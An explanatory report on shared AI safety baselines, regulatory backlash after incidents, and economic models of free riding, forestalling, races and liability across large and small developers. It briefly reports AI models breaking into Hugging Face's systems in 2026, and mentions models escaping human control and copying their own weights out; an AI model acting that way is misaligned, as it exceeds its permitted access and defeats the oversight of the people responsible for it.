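# Shared safety baselines and regulatory backlash after AI incidents, for large and small developers

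## What a shared safety baseline is and what it is supposed to prevent

A shared safety baseline is a minimum set of safety practices that competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all agree to follow. They may do so because they promised to, because an industry body requires it for membership, or because the law requires it. Advocates argue that a baseline serves developers' own interests as well as safety. If one developer has a preventable accident, the public may lose trust in AI generally, and governments may respond with strict rules for every developer, including careful ones. Careful firms therefore have a stake in how careless rivals behave. Critics reply that industry baselines delay laws the public needs, or that large firms use them to impose costs on small ones.

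The pattern is older than AI and appeared in the American drug industry in 1937. That June, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that doctors had been giving safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison best known as an antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, before sending out 633 shipments. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* counts 105 deaths. Many of the dead were children. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, but no law required the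 company to test the product or check the literature. Federal inspectors could seize the stock only on the technicality that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required drug makers to prove a new drug safe before selling it.

An AI start-up would be in Massengill's place if it released a model without a test that its larger rivals run routinely, people were harmed, and a legislature wrote rules for all of them. The case raises the questions of whether a common minimum of testing would have spared the rivals that law, and whether it would have been worth the start-up's money. Massengill was not tiny, with about 200 salesmen, and large firms can be careless too. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the models that broke into the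 systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI.

### Terms

A preventable incident is a harmful event that practices known and affordable at the time would probably have stopped. The elixir case clearly qualifies, although the firm's owner insisted that nobody could have foreseen the results. AI incidents will often be harder to classify, because the methods are new and experts may disagree about what a competent developer should have known.

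Regulatory backlash means rules or orders that governments adopt soon after an incident, and that are stricter or broader than those they would likely have adopted without it. Some writers treat backlash as bad by definition. Engelhardt and Maurer, for example, define it as "excessive government regulation" in *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a working paper on products that terrorists could turn into weapons. The definition here leaves open whether the stricter rule is bad.

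Spillover is the loss of trust, or the new legal burden, that one firm's incident brings on firms that had no part in it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of the American chemical industry, Barnett and King (2008) give two reasons why regulators penalise whole industries. A single policy is easier to administer, and regulators often cannot tell the good performers from the bad. When the US government could not establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup. Investors can also penalise uninvolved firms. Barnett and King cite earlier research in which General Motors lost more market value from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did.

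This report groups developers by size. Large developers are the few leading laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mid-sized developers are funded model makers with much less revenue. Small developers are start-ups, groups that publish open models for anyone to download, and firms that build products on other companies' models. A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the most capable level; laws often draw that line at 10^26 training operations. A size threshold is a cutoff of this kind, set by computing power, revenue or spending. Thresholds are useful because many safety duties carry a fixed compliance cost, which is about the same for any firm and so is a heavier burden on a small one.

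### What form a baseline takes and what it contains

The loosest form of shared baseline is a voluntary commitment. Leading developers publish frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. A company can rewrite its own policy, however, and Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* criticizes voluntary codes because, by definition, nobody can enforce them.

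A membership rule goes further, because a self-regulatory body may inspect or expel its members. Such a body is an organisation that an industry runs or funds to set standards for its members. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with its competitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to proceed without government oversight.

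Firms can also agree on a technical standard that specifies how to run a test or protect a file. Customers sometimes enforce such standards. Engelhardt and Maurer describe how big pharmaceutical companies demanded that makers of artificial DNA adopt precautions against terrorism, and the resulting private standards went beyond the official ones.

The last form is a legal minimum. In practice the forms mix. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that a company that declines to sign must show by other means that it meets the underlying AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans.

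Whether anyone outside the industry checks probably matters more than the label. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 analysis of how to govern AI models once they are in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four governance scenarios, largely because some safeguards need a trusted third party to certify them. That rating depends on defining self-regulation as having no independent certifier, so an industry body with accredited laboratories and real auditors could score better.

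As for contents, four practices recur, and the European code gives a detailed version of each in Kodama and Chen's summary.

- Testing before release. Developers assess whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, assist cyberattacks, manipulate people harmfully or escape human control. The code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with the model before release.
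- Security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. Signatories must protect at least against outside attackers other than states and against insiders, a category that includes a model copying itself out.
- Incident reporting. The deadlines are two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.
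- Outside audit. Qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer than an earlier one.

Some of these measures cost a small developer more than others. Incident reporting costs little until an incident happens, but securing model weights and weeks of expert testing cost money before the firm has sold anything.

### The argument in five claims

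*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out in full the argument as it applies to AI. The paper ends by recommending an insurance mandate. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research. The paper's model is the American nuclear industry, whose plant owners concluded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other". The argument consists of five claims, each of which could be wrong independently of the others.

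1. One firm's incident harms all firms. Trout warns that one careless developer could devastate the industry. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of AI, compares the danger to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended interest in airships, in Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. An article in Just Security points out that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, while nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. These are analogies, and they may flatter the claim: travellers could switch to aeroplanes and utilities to coal, and it is unclear what users of AI would switch to. Trout adds a complication. If a government thinks an industry vital, it may rescue the firms after a disaster, and the more likely a rescue is, the less likely a backlash.

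2. A baseline makes such incidents rarer. This requires that the baseline include the practice that would have stopped the accident, and that firms carry it out when nobody is looking. Barnett and King report an awkward finding from earlier research: several much-studied self-regulatory bodies benefited firms in their industries, yet scholars found no evidence that they limited members' harmful practices. Where the danger is deliberate misuse, gaps in coverage are especially costly, since attackers can be expected to seek out whichever firm has the lowest standard.

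3. Enough firms will adopt it. The standard obstacle is free riding, enjoying the protection of other firms' safety efforts without paying for one's own. Good intentions do not remove the problem. Trout invokes the "unilateralist's curse": if many developers each judge for themselves whether a model is safe to release, the chance that at least one judges wrongly rises with their number, even when all of them mean well. Adoption can also unravel. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a single defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once. Felstead (2025) adds that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter laboratories from cooperating on safety at all. OpenAI, in an essay on such cooperation, looks for the remedy in smaller rewards for defecting: makers of USB connectors keep to the standard because a connector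 that departs from it fits almost nothing.

4. If an incident happens anyway, regulators hold off or treat adherents more mildly. Milder treatment may take the form of a safe harbour, a rule that gives firms lighter duties or less liability if they keep to a recognised standard. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. So regulatory goodwill depends heavily on adoption. Whether it would outlast a disaster is a further matter.

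5. All this is as true for small firms as for large ones. A start-up with thin reserves could be the first to go under if customers and investors desert the industry. It also has the most to save by free riding, and the least revenue over which to spread a fixed cost. Small firms do not always want the weaker rule, however. In the synthetic DNA industry, Engelhardt and Maurer report, small companies consistently advocated higher standards, perhaps because a chief executive's convictions carry more weight in a small company.

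Not every conclusion depends on all five. The public safety case requires only that the practices work and that enough firms follow them, and it holds even if regulators give no credit for doing so. Joining to protect one's own business makes sense only if spillover is real and the baseline either prevents incidents or softens the response to them. The argument for small developers to join fails if their costs exceed the value of their share of that protection.

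The claim about milder regulators also involves two ideas that are easily confused because both are called preemption. The first is forestalling, in which firms adopt voluntary standards so that government does not legislate, or legislates more mildly. Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), describes firms trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that onerous rules are unnecessary. Malhotra and colleagues call this preemption in their title. The second is the meaning in American law, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A developer might want both but get only the second, because a federal statute could be stricter than every state law it replaced.

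### The case against

Critics worry that voluntary standards will persuade officials to wait. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of activism, self-regulation and government rules, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Malhotra and colleagues describe their result as evidence of an understudied source of corporate power. If drug makers had signed a modest testing code in 1935 and Congress had shelved its drug bill in response, any company outside the code could still have legally sold an untested solvent to children.

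The other charge concerns competition. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the leading laboratories wanted complicated safety rules that only they could meet, so that start-ups could not challenge them. Sacks was attacking particular companies, but the mechanism he described is plausible. In Engelhardt and Maurer's model, established suppliers may be able to keep new ones out by proposing a high standard. A baseline can exclude start-ups and still be too weak to protect the public if it demands expensive paperwork but prevents few accidents.

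Some of these objections are compatible with common standards. Brookings, for instance, calls for a supervised process in which companies and civil society develop standards together and the market rewards firms that exceed them. This would also be a shared baseline, but its purpose would be to involve public authority rather than keep it away.

### Harsh laws, mistaken laws and the law that would have come anyway

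The argument so far assumes that a strict law after an accident is something to avoid, which may be true for firms but depends on the law for everyone else. Ballentine, then a staff writer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), credits the 1938 Act with saving the country, 25 years later, from a disaster like the one the sedative thalidomide caused in Germany and England. If that is right, an industry code that prevented the Act would have done the public great harm, even if drug makers had preferred it. Engelhardt and Maurer also note that backlash can be rational where violations are hard to detect, because the threat of a severe response gives firms a reason to take care.

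Legal scholars of finance disagree about laws passed after crises. John Coffee, in *The political economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), argues that legislators can overcome the financial industry's resistance to comprehensive reform only after a catastrophic market collapse. Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, accepts that most important financial regulation follows crises but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Romano argues that legislators under pressure act before anyone understands the causes of a crisis, so they adopt proposals that advocates had prepared for other problems. The resulting laws are hard to undo. Congress, for example, took decades to repeal the separation of commercial from investment banking that it had imposed in 1933. Romano wants crisis laws to include sunset provisions, which force a later review. Much of the disagreement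 is about whether waiting would produce a better-informed law, as Romano expects, or no comprehensive law at all, as Coffee's account suggests it might.

The hardest problem in judging the whole argument is the counterfactual. Backlash is the difference between the law that passed and the law that would have passed without the incident, and we can observe only the first. The bill that became the 1938 Act was already before Congress when the elixir killed its first patients. According to the FDA, it languished there for five years before it passed, and Ballentine adds that most of the disputes over it had been settled by 1937. Some reform was probably coming. The deaths plausibly affected when the Act passed and led to its section on new drugs, which Congress added to prevent a repetition. Calling the entire Act backlash would therefore overstate the effect, although the section on new drugs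 was the part that mattered most to drug makers.

Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call it a commonplace that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, but complain that this belief "remains virtually unexamined" in empirical work. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues quote that complaint in *Recalibrating risk* (2017) and offer counterexamples. Mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy arguably brought no significant regulatory change in the United States, while the Acid Rain Program of 1990 was adopted without a preceding crisis. A list of famous disasters and the laws that followed them omits both kinds of case, which makes backlash look more certain than it is.

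Prevention poses the same difficulty, since an accident that a baseline stopped leaves no record. The Three Mile Island accident happened even though a private insurer already covered plant operators and, the evidence suggests, made real efforts to monitor them. Trout concedes that it is quite difficult to judge how many such accidents there would have been without the insurer.

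## Economic models: shared blame, free riding and races

Economists can run a model with and without a rule and compare the results, which is impossible with a historical case such as the elixir poisonings of 1937. They specify what each firm wants, knows and can do, then work out what firms would choose in their own interest. The conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Many of the models relevant to shared baselines come from the study of corruption and pollution, and economists have since built others for AI.

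### How suspicion spreads through a trade

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993; journal version 1996) tries to explain why a group's past conduct continues to affect its members' reputations. Its main application is corruption, but the model fits any trade in which buyers cannot fully check a seller's record.

In each period a buyer meets a seller. Some sellers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they gain from it. The buyer knows roughly how common each type is and has some chance of learning about any past cheating by this seller. The buyer then offers either a valuable job that requires trust or a less valuable one in which cheating does less damage.

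In the simplest version, an opportunist stays honest if G < δx(B − b), where G is the gain from cheating in one period, x is the chance that a buyer discovers past cheating, B − b is what the seller loses each period by getting the lesser job, and δ is the weight the seller puts on the next period. If B − b is $10m a year, x is 30% and δ is 0.9, the seller stays honest as long as cheating gains less than $2.7m. This incentive exists only while buyers trust sellers with clean records. If most sellers cheat, buyers offer everyone the lesser job, and a seller gains nothing by staying honest. Tirole shows that either honesty with trust or cheating with suspicion can persist in the same trade, with the same mix of people.

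A temporary shock can permanently turn an honest trade corrupt. Suppose cheating becomes so profitable for one period that every opportunist cheats, and then conditions return to normal. The opportunists now have tainted records and little left to protect, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but buyers cannot tell them from veterans whose cheating has not been discovered. If this suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers find honesty unprofitable and cheat too. The trade stays corrupt even after everyone involved in the original episode has left, and a one-period crackdown does not end the corruption. Tirole presents this as an example that requires particular conditions, such as slow turnover among sellers.

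In the case of AI, the buyers in the model correspond to customers or legislators, and the cheating corresponds to skipping safety tests. An honest start-up could then lose trust because of a scandal that happened before it was founded. Collective reputation matters in the model only because individual records are hard to see, so published audits and incident reports could protect a careful firm even if its rivals refuse to join any baseline. However, the shock in the model is a period in which all the opportunists misbehave, so the model does not show that one firm's accident can ruin an industry.

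In Tirole's other version, customers see only the average quality of a company's goods, and the company disciplines workers mainly by firing them. A good reputation lets the company charge more, which makes its jobs worth keeping, so workers take care. In a company with a poor reputation, workers have less to lose, so the threat of dismissal is weak. Similarly, a self-regulatory body that relies on expulsion would find its threat weakest after a scandal had made membership worthless.

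### When forestalling pays

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998; journal version 2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model forestalling regulation as a three-stage game. Identical firms first choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily, and cannot reverse that choice. Consumers see this choice and decide whether to organise politically. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Finally, the firms compete in the market.

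Firms can forestall a law because political campaigns are expensive. Suppose a campaign would win consumers a law worth $10m to them but would cost them $3m. A voluntary cut worth a little over $7m to consumers is then enough to stop them campaigning, and the firms avoid the further cuts the law would have required. If organising is very costly, consumers never do it and firms can safely do nothing. If it is very cheap, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting the law. Forestalling is worthwhile for firms between these extremes, and over a wider range of campaign costs when they can agree on a joint effort than when each acts alone. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour an antitrust policy that lets industries coordinate on voluntary measures, the kind of cooperation that Felstead thinks AI laboratories may be too nervous to try.

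The model does not include accidents, but a disaster gives campaigners members, money and attention, which makes organising easier. The model therefore suggests that a voluntary programme just strong enough to keep the public quiet before a disaster could be far too weak afterwards. This is a reason to doubt that the regulatory goodwill Malhotra and colleagues measured would survive a serious incident.

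Consumers also gain from forestalling in this model, provided that lobbying by one side does not much change how well the other side's lobbying works. They refrain from lobbying only if the voluntary cut leaves them better off than lobbying would. But this gain is relative to the law that lobbying would have produced, which Maxwell and colleagues find is weaker than the best law for society. A voluntary programme can fall even further short of what is best for society. The result also requires consumers to see exactly what firms have done, which is much harder with AI safety work than with smokestack emissions.

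As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues point out that American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered them. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases for each dollar of output, which is consistent with companies fearing regulation. But the federal government had also begun publishing plants' releases, and companies whose share prices fell most on the news later cut their releases more than their peers did. Some of the decline may therefore reflect pressure from investors.

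Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, find that a regulator and a single firm can always reach a voluntary agreement that benefits both, and that the agreement is generally more demanding when a law is more likely. With several firms, free riding can prevent agreement. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites a number of scholars who think voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat of regulation.

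Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that this need not hold. In their model, an industry can prevent a campaign for a law by voluntarily cutting pollution by M − k/p, where M is the cut the law would require, k is the cost of campaigning and p is the chance that the bill passes. Suppose the law would require a cut of 0.5, campaigning costs 0.05, and the cost of cutting pollution is the square of the cut. If the bill has a 15% chance of passing, the industry volunteers a third of the required cut and there is no campaign. At 50% it volunteers nothing, because preventing the campaign would cost 0.16, while waiting to see whether the bill passes costs 0.125 on average. At 90% it volunteers 89% of the required cut. A government that hopes to get safety commitments from AI companies could therefore get less from a bill with a middling chance of passing than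 from one that is unlikely to pass.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, examine which firms cut pollution when a regulatory threat applies to a whole industry. In their simplest example, two identical firms will face a tax unless they reach a joint pollution target. If they share the effort, each earns $96. If one does everything, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. If neither acts, each pays the tax and earns $64. Each firm would prefer the other to meet the target, but would rather meet it alone than pay the tax. One firm therefore takes part, the other free rides, and the industry still meets the target. Because the firms are identical, the model cannot predict which one will free ride. But Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run by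 trade associations.

### A worked example with one large firm and ten small ones

The result changes when developers differ in size. In an example with invented figures, an industry has one large developer and ten small ones, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious incident in a given year. A safety baseline costs any firm $2m a year and lowers its chance of an incident to 0.5%. Any incident, whoever causes it, leads to a law that costs the large firm $300m and each small firm $15m.

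To find the chance of backlash, multiply together each firm's chance of avoiding an incident and subtract the result from one:

- nobody adopts: 1 − 0.98¹¹ = 19.9%
- only the large firm adopts: 1 − 0.995 × 0.98¹⁰ = 18.7%
- everybody adopts: 1 − 0.995¹¹ = 5.4%

For each of these chances, a firm's expected yearly cost is the chance multiplied by the cost of the law, plus $2m if the firm adopts.

| Who adopts | Chance of backlash | Large firm's expected cost | Each small firm's expected cost |
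|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19.9% | $59.8m | $3.0m |
| Large firm only | 18.7% | $58.1m | $2.8m |
| Everybody | 5.4% | $18.1m | $2.8m |

A firm that adopts the baseline alone lowers the chance of backlash by 1.23 percentage points. For the large firm, that is worth 1.23% of $300m, or $3.7m, which is more than the $2m the baseline costs. For a small firm, it is worth 1.23% of $15m, or $0.18m, so adopting alone would lose it about $1.8m a year. If every firm adopted, the chance would fall by 14.6 points. That is worth $2.2m to each small firm, slightly more than the baseline costs, so small firms would all be better off than if no firm adopted, but none has a reason to adopt first.

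A small firm also has no reason to stay once the others have joined. If ten firms adopt the baseline and one small firm does not, the chance of backlash is 6.8%. The small firm then expects to pay $1.0m, compared with $2.8m if it also adopted. It therefore has an incentive to free ride, even if it is not reckless.

The last column of the table shows that once the large firm has adopted the baseline, the small firms gain practically nothing by joining as a group. Their joining lowers the chance of backlash by another 13.3 percentage points, which is worth $2.0m to each of them, the same as the baseline costs. The large firm gains $40m, so it could pay the entire $20m bill for the ten small firms and still come out $20m ahead. On these numbers, appeals to a start-up's own interest are weak, and the large firm has good reason to give away testing tools or pay for audits.

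With a safe harbour, the law exempts any firm that had adopted the baseline, even if that firm caused the incident. A small firm that adopts when nobody else has avoids an expected loss of $3.0m (a 19.9% chance of losing $15m). If everyone else has already adopted, it avoids an expected loss of only $1.0m, because the chance is 6.8%. The baseline still costs $2m, so small firms join only until the saving falls below that amount. The large firm and five small ones adopt. The fifth small firm saves $2.04m by joining, while a sixth would save $1.84m. The chance of backlash is then 12.3%.

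A safe harbour therefore achieves much more than an appeal to shared interest, but the incentive to join weakens with each firm that joins, because the law becomes less likely and staying outside becomes less risky. All ten small firms would join only if the baseline cost each of them less than about $1.0m or the law cost outsiders more than about $29m.

A more serious weakness is that nearly all of the exemption's value comes from escaping the law and very little from preventing accidents. If the baseline prevented no accidents, the chance of backlash would stay at 19.9% however many firms adopted it, the exemption would still be worth $3.0m to each small firm, and all eleven would join. High membership is therefore poor evidence that a scheme works, so a regulator who offers a safe harbour has to check whether the required practices prevent anything. Legislators might also refuse to honour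 the exemption after a disaster, especially for the firm that caused it.

### Races

In the example, safety costs money. For an AI developer it may also take time, which a rival can use to get ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model of this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it.

In one model, several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers that victory as bad as a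 disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can catch up by cutting its safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up accepts defeat only if s is no more than Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

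If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible leads, is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A close race is more likely with more competitors. Halving enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42%. Bova, Müller and Harack propose reducing enmity with a windfall clause, which would require the winner to give away a share of any enormous profits. If teams valued the donations as much as winning, a pledge of half the prize would halve the effective enmity. To deal with free riding, they suggest that the pledge bind only if every competitor signs.

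In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), firms choose only between safe and unsafe development, and can copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe firms move s times as fast as safe ones (s here is speed, not the safety level above) and face a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their gains. The other variables are the number of rounds needed to finish, the final prize, the earnings in each round, the cost of precautions and the chance that someone catches an unsafe firm. When the prize is large and near, only s and p matter much.

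If both firms are safe, each can expect half the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish s times sooner, and each can expect (1 − p) × s times as much per round, so they are better off safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which gives firms a further reason to be unsafe. Because a firm may meet either kind of opponent, the safe strategy spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

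Han and colleagues describe a "dilemma zone", a range of disaster risk in which firms cut safety although all of them would earn more if none did. If unsafe firms move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the zone runs from a 33% to a 78% risk of disaster. Above that range, firms stay safe without a rule because they fear disaster. Below it, they earn more by taking the risk, so a safety rule would reduce their earnings. As the number of firms increases, the zone expands until it covers the higher risks at which fear had been enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a separate model with a similar result, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

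Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the players, which leaves out people outside the race, such as someone harmed by an AI system they never bought. A race could therefore fall in the zone where regulation is inadvisable under their model and still leave the public much worse off.

Firms that keep watching each other may behave better than this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits grow 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both keep to the pace of safety research. Pacing is better for both if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 5% a year. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At high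 risk, pacing is stable and racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are stable, so firms may still race even if they would all prefer to slow down.

This account of voluntary restraint is more hopeful, but it depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason for a shared baseline to require disclosure of internal models as well as released ones.

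*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators, which a government licenses and pays to inspect firms. The paper recommends paying these inspectors all the time, except when they miss unsafe conduct that they should have found. This requires the government to keep enough expertise to recognise a miss. Good inspection is expensive, and a bounty for each unsafe firm caught would stop funding it once competent inspectors had deterred unsafe conduct and had nobody left to catch.

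### A weak floor under the wrong firm

Many small developers adapt a large company's model for a particular use, such as medicine or law, rather than race at the frontier. Legislators must then decide which of the two firms a safety rule should bind. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak minimum imposed only on the adapting firm can make the final product less safe.

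In their simplest model, a general developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and a specialist may then raise it. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which the firms share equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each firm earns 3.

Suppose a rule now requires the specialist alone to deliver safety of at least 1.6, which is less than the product already achieves. The general developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the minimum. Its revenue falls from 4 to 3.2, but it saves its whole cost of 1, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.2. The rule therefore lowers safety to 1.6 and shifts profit from the small specialist to the large general developer, leaving the specialist with only 0.64.

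Minimums on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the general developer must reach 1.1 and the finished product 2.2, safety rises above its original level and each firm earns 3.19, more than with no rule. Each firm would have liked to promise extra effort if the other did the same, and the law makes those promises credible. These figures hold the revenue split fixed. In the full model, the firms bargain over the split after learning the rule, and Laufer and colleagues report that the backfiring persists across a wide range of settings.

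Weak safety rules do not backfire in every model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models several specialists competing for customers and ties the cost of safety to the amount of training data. Minimum standards then raise safety whether they apply to the supplier or its customers, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Those drafting a rule therefore have reason to guard against backfiring, but not to expect every weak rule to fail.

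### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may want a baseline for reasons unrelated to safety. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals shrink or leave, the market price rises, and the firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does.

A fixed compliance cost works this way. Suppose the large developer has a million subscribers and a small one has 50,000. The $2m baseline costs the large developer $2 per subscriber and the small one $40. If some small firms close and the large developer can then charge each subscriber $5 more without losing customers, it earns an extra $5m after spending $2m, so it would support the baseline even if the baseline prevented no accidents.

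This makes the large firm's motives hard to judge. In the worked example, it had an honest reason to want the baseline to cover every small firm, and here it has a selfish reason to want the same rule. It would say the same things in public in both cases. Its conduct might differ, because a firm that fears backlash gains by making compliance cheap for others, while a firm that wants fewer competitors gains by making it expensive. Open testing tools, lighter duties for low-risk products and help with audits fit a fear of backlash much better than a wish for fewer competitors.

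In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the agreement between the industry and the regulator. If that holds for AI, a shared baseline could reflect one company's position more than the needs of a typical member.

### Firms too small to pay

The worked example left out what a firm loses through its own accident, such as lawsuits and departing customers. Those losses could make a baseline worthwhile without any backlash. For a small firm in the example, they would have to reach about $120m, because the baseline lowers the firm's own chance of an incident by only 1.5 percentage points and $1.8m a year of the cost is left to justify. Many start-ups are worth less than $120m, so they cannot lose that much.

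Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Suppose a start-up worth $30m could cause $1 billion of harm. A $2m precaution that lowers the annual chance of that harm by 1.5 percentage points would save society an average of $15m a year. It would save the start-up only $0.45m a year, because the start-up can lose no more than $30m. A rational start-up would therefore decline to take the precaution, and the threat of a larger lawsuit would not change its decision. This problem is separate from free riding and would remain if the start-up were the only firm in its industry.

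Large developers can be judgment-proof too if the disaster is big enough. Trout uses damages of about $20 billion as a practical test for frontier firms, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that sum. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could pay alone for a catastrophe larger than Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage.

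Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay what the responsible firm cannot. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by measures such as its computing power and revenue. The scheme copies the American state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails. It is mainly meant to give companies a financial reason, before any accident, to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common practices. In the example above, the start-up's accident would leave $970m unpaid. A large developer that had to cover 80% of that would gain about $11.6m a year, on average, from getting the start-up to adopt the $2m baseline.

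One objection is moral hazard, since firms may take more risks if others will cover their losses. Friedman suggests that the cleanest safeguard is to make the responsible firm spend everything it has before the others contribute, which leaves it no better off than under ordinary law. Friedman adds that this may not suit AI, because a firm's collapse could set back safety work or pass its assets to less scrupulous owners, and offers alternatives such as a fixed sum above which the others start to pay. Even the strict rule gives the firm no new reason of its own to be careful. The start-up still risks only its $30m, so the scheme relies on pressure from its peers. If many firms each hold a small share, they may free ride by leaving the monitoring to others. Peer pressure could also turn into exclusion, because a large company that must pay for a small rival's accidents has a defensible reason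 to want that rival out of the market.

Friedman designed the scheme for frontier firms, so it would probably exclude start-ups, where the shortage of assets is worst. Compulsory insurance could reach them, since premiums are due before any accident happens. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends the nuclear industry's arrangement, in which the developer alone is liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap that insurers can cover. Bankruptcy already limits what any firm will pay, so a cap is less lenient than it sounds. The burden on small developers would depend on whether insurers could price their risk accurately, and a cautious insurer might charge more than a start-up could afford.

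### What the models cannot show

None of these models measures how large the effects are in the real AI industry. The worked example assumed that any incident leads to the law. If a year with an incident had only a 50% chance of leading to it, every benefit of avoiding backlash would halve. Adopting alone would then be worth $1.8m to the large firm, less than the baseline costs, and no firm would adopt it. Whether adoption is in a firm's own interest can therefore depend on a probability that no one has measured for AI.

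The calculation also assumes, for convenience, that incidents are independent. But ten start-ups that build on the same AI model could inherit the same flaw and fail in the same week. Ten separate baselines would then add much less protection than multiplying the probabilities implies, and the model supplier's testing would matter more than anything the start-ups did.

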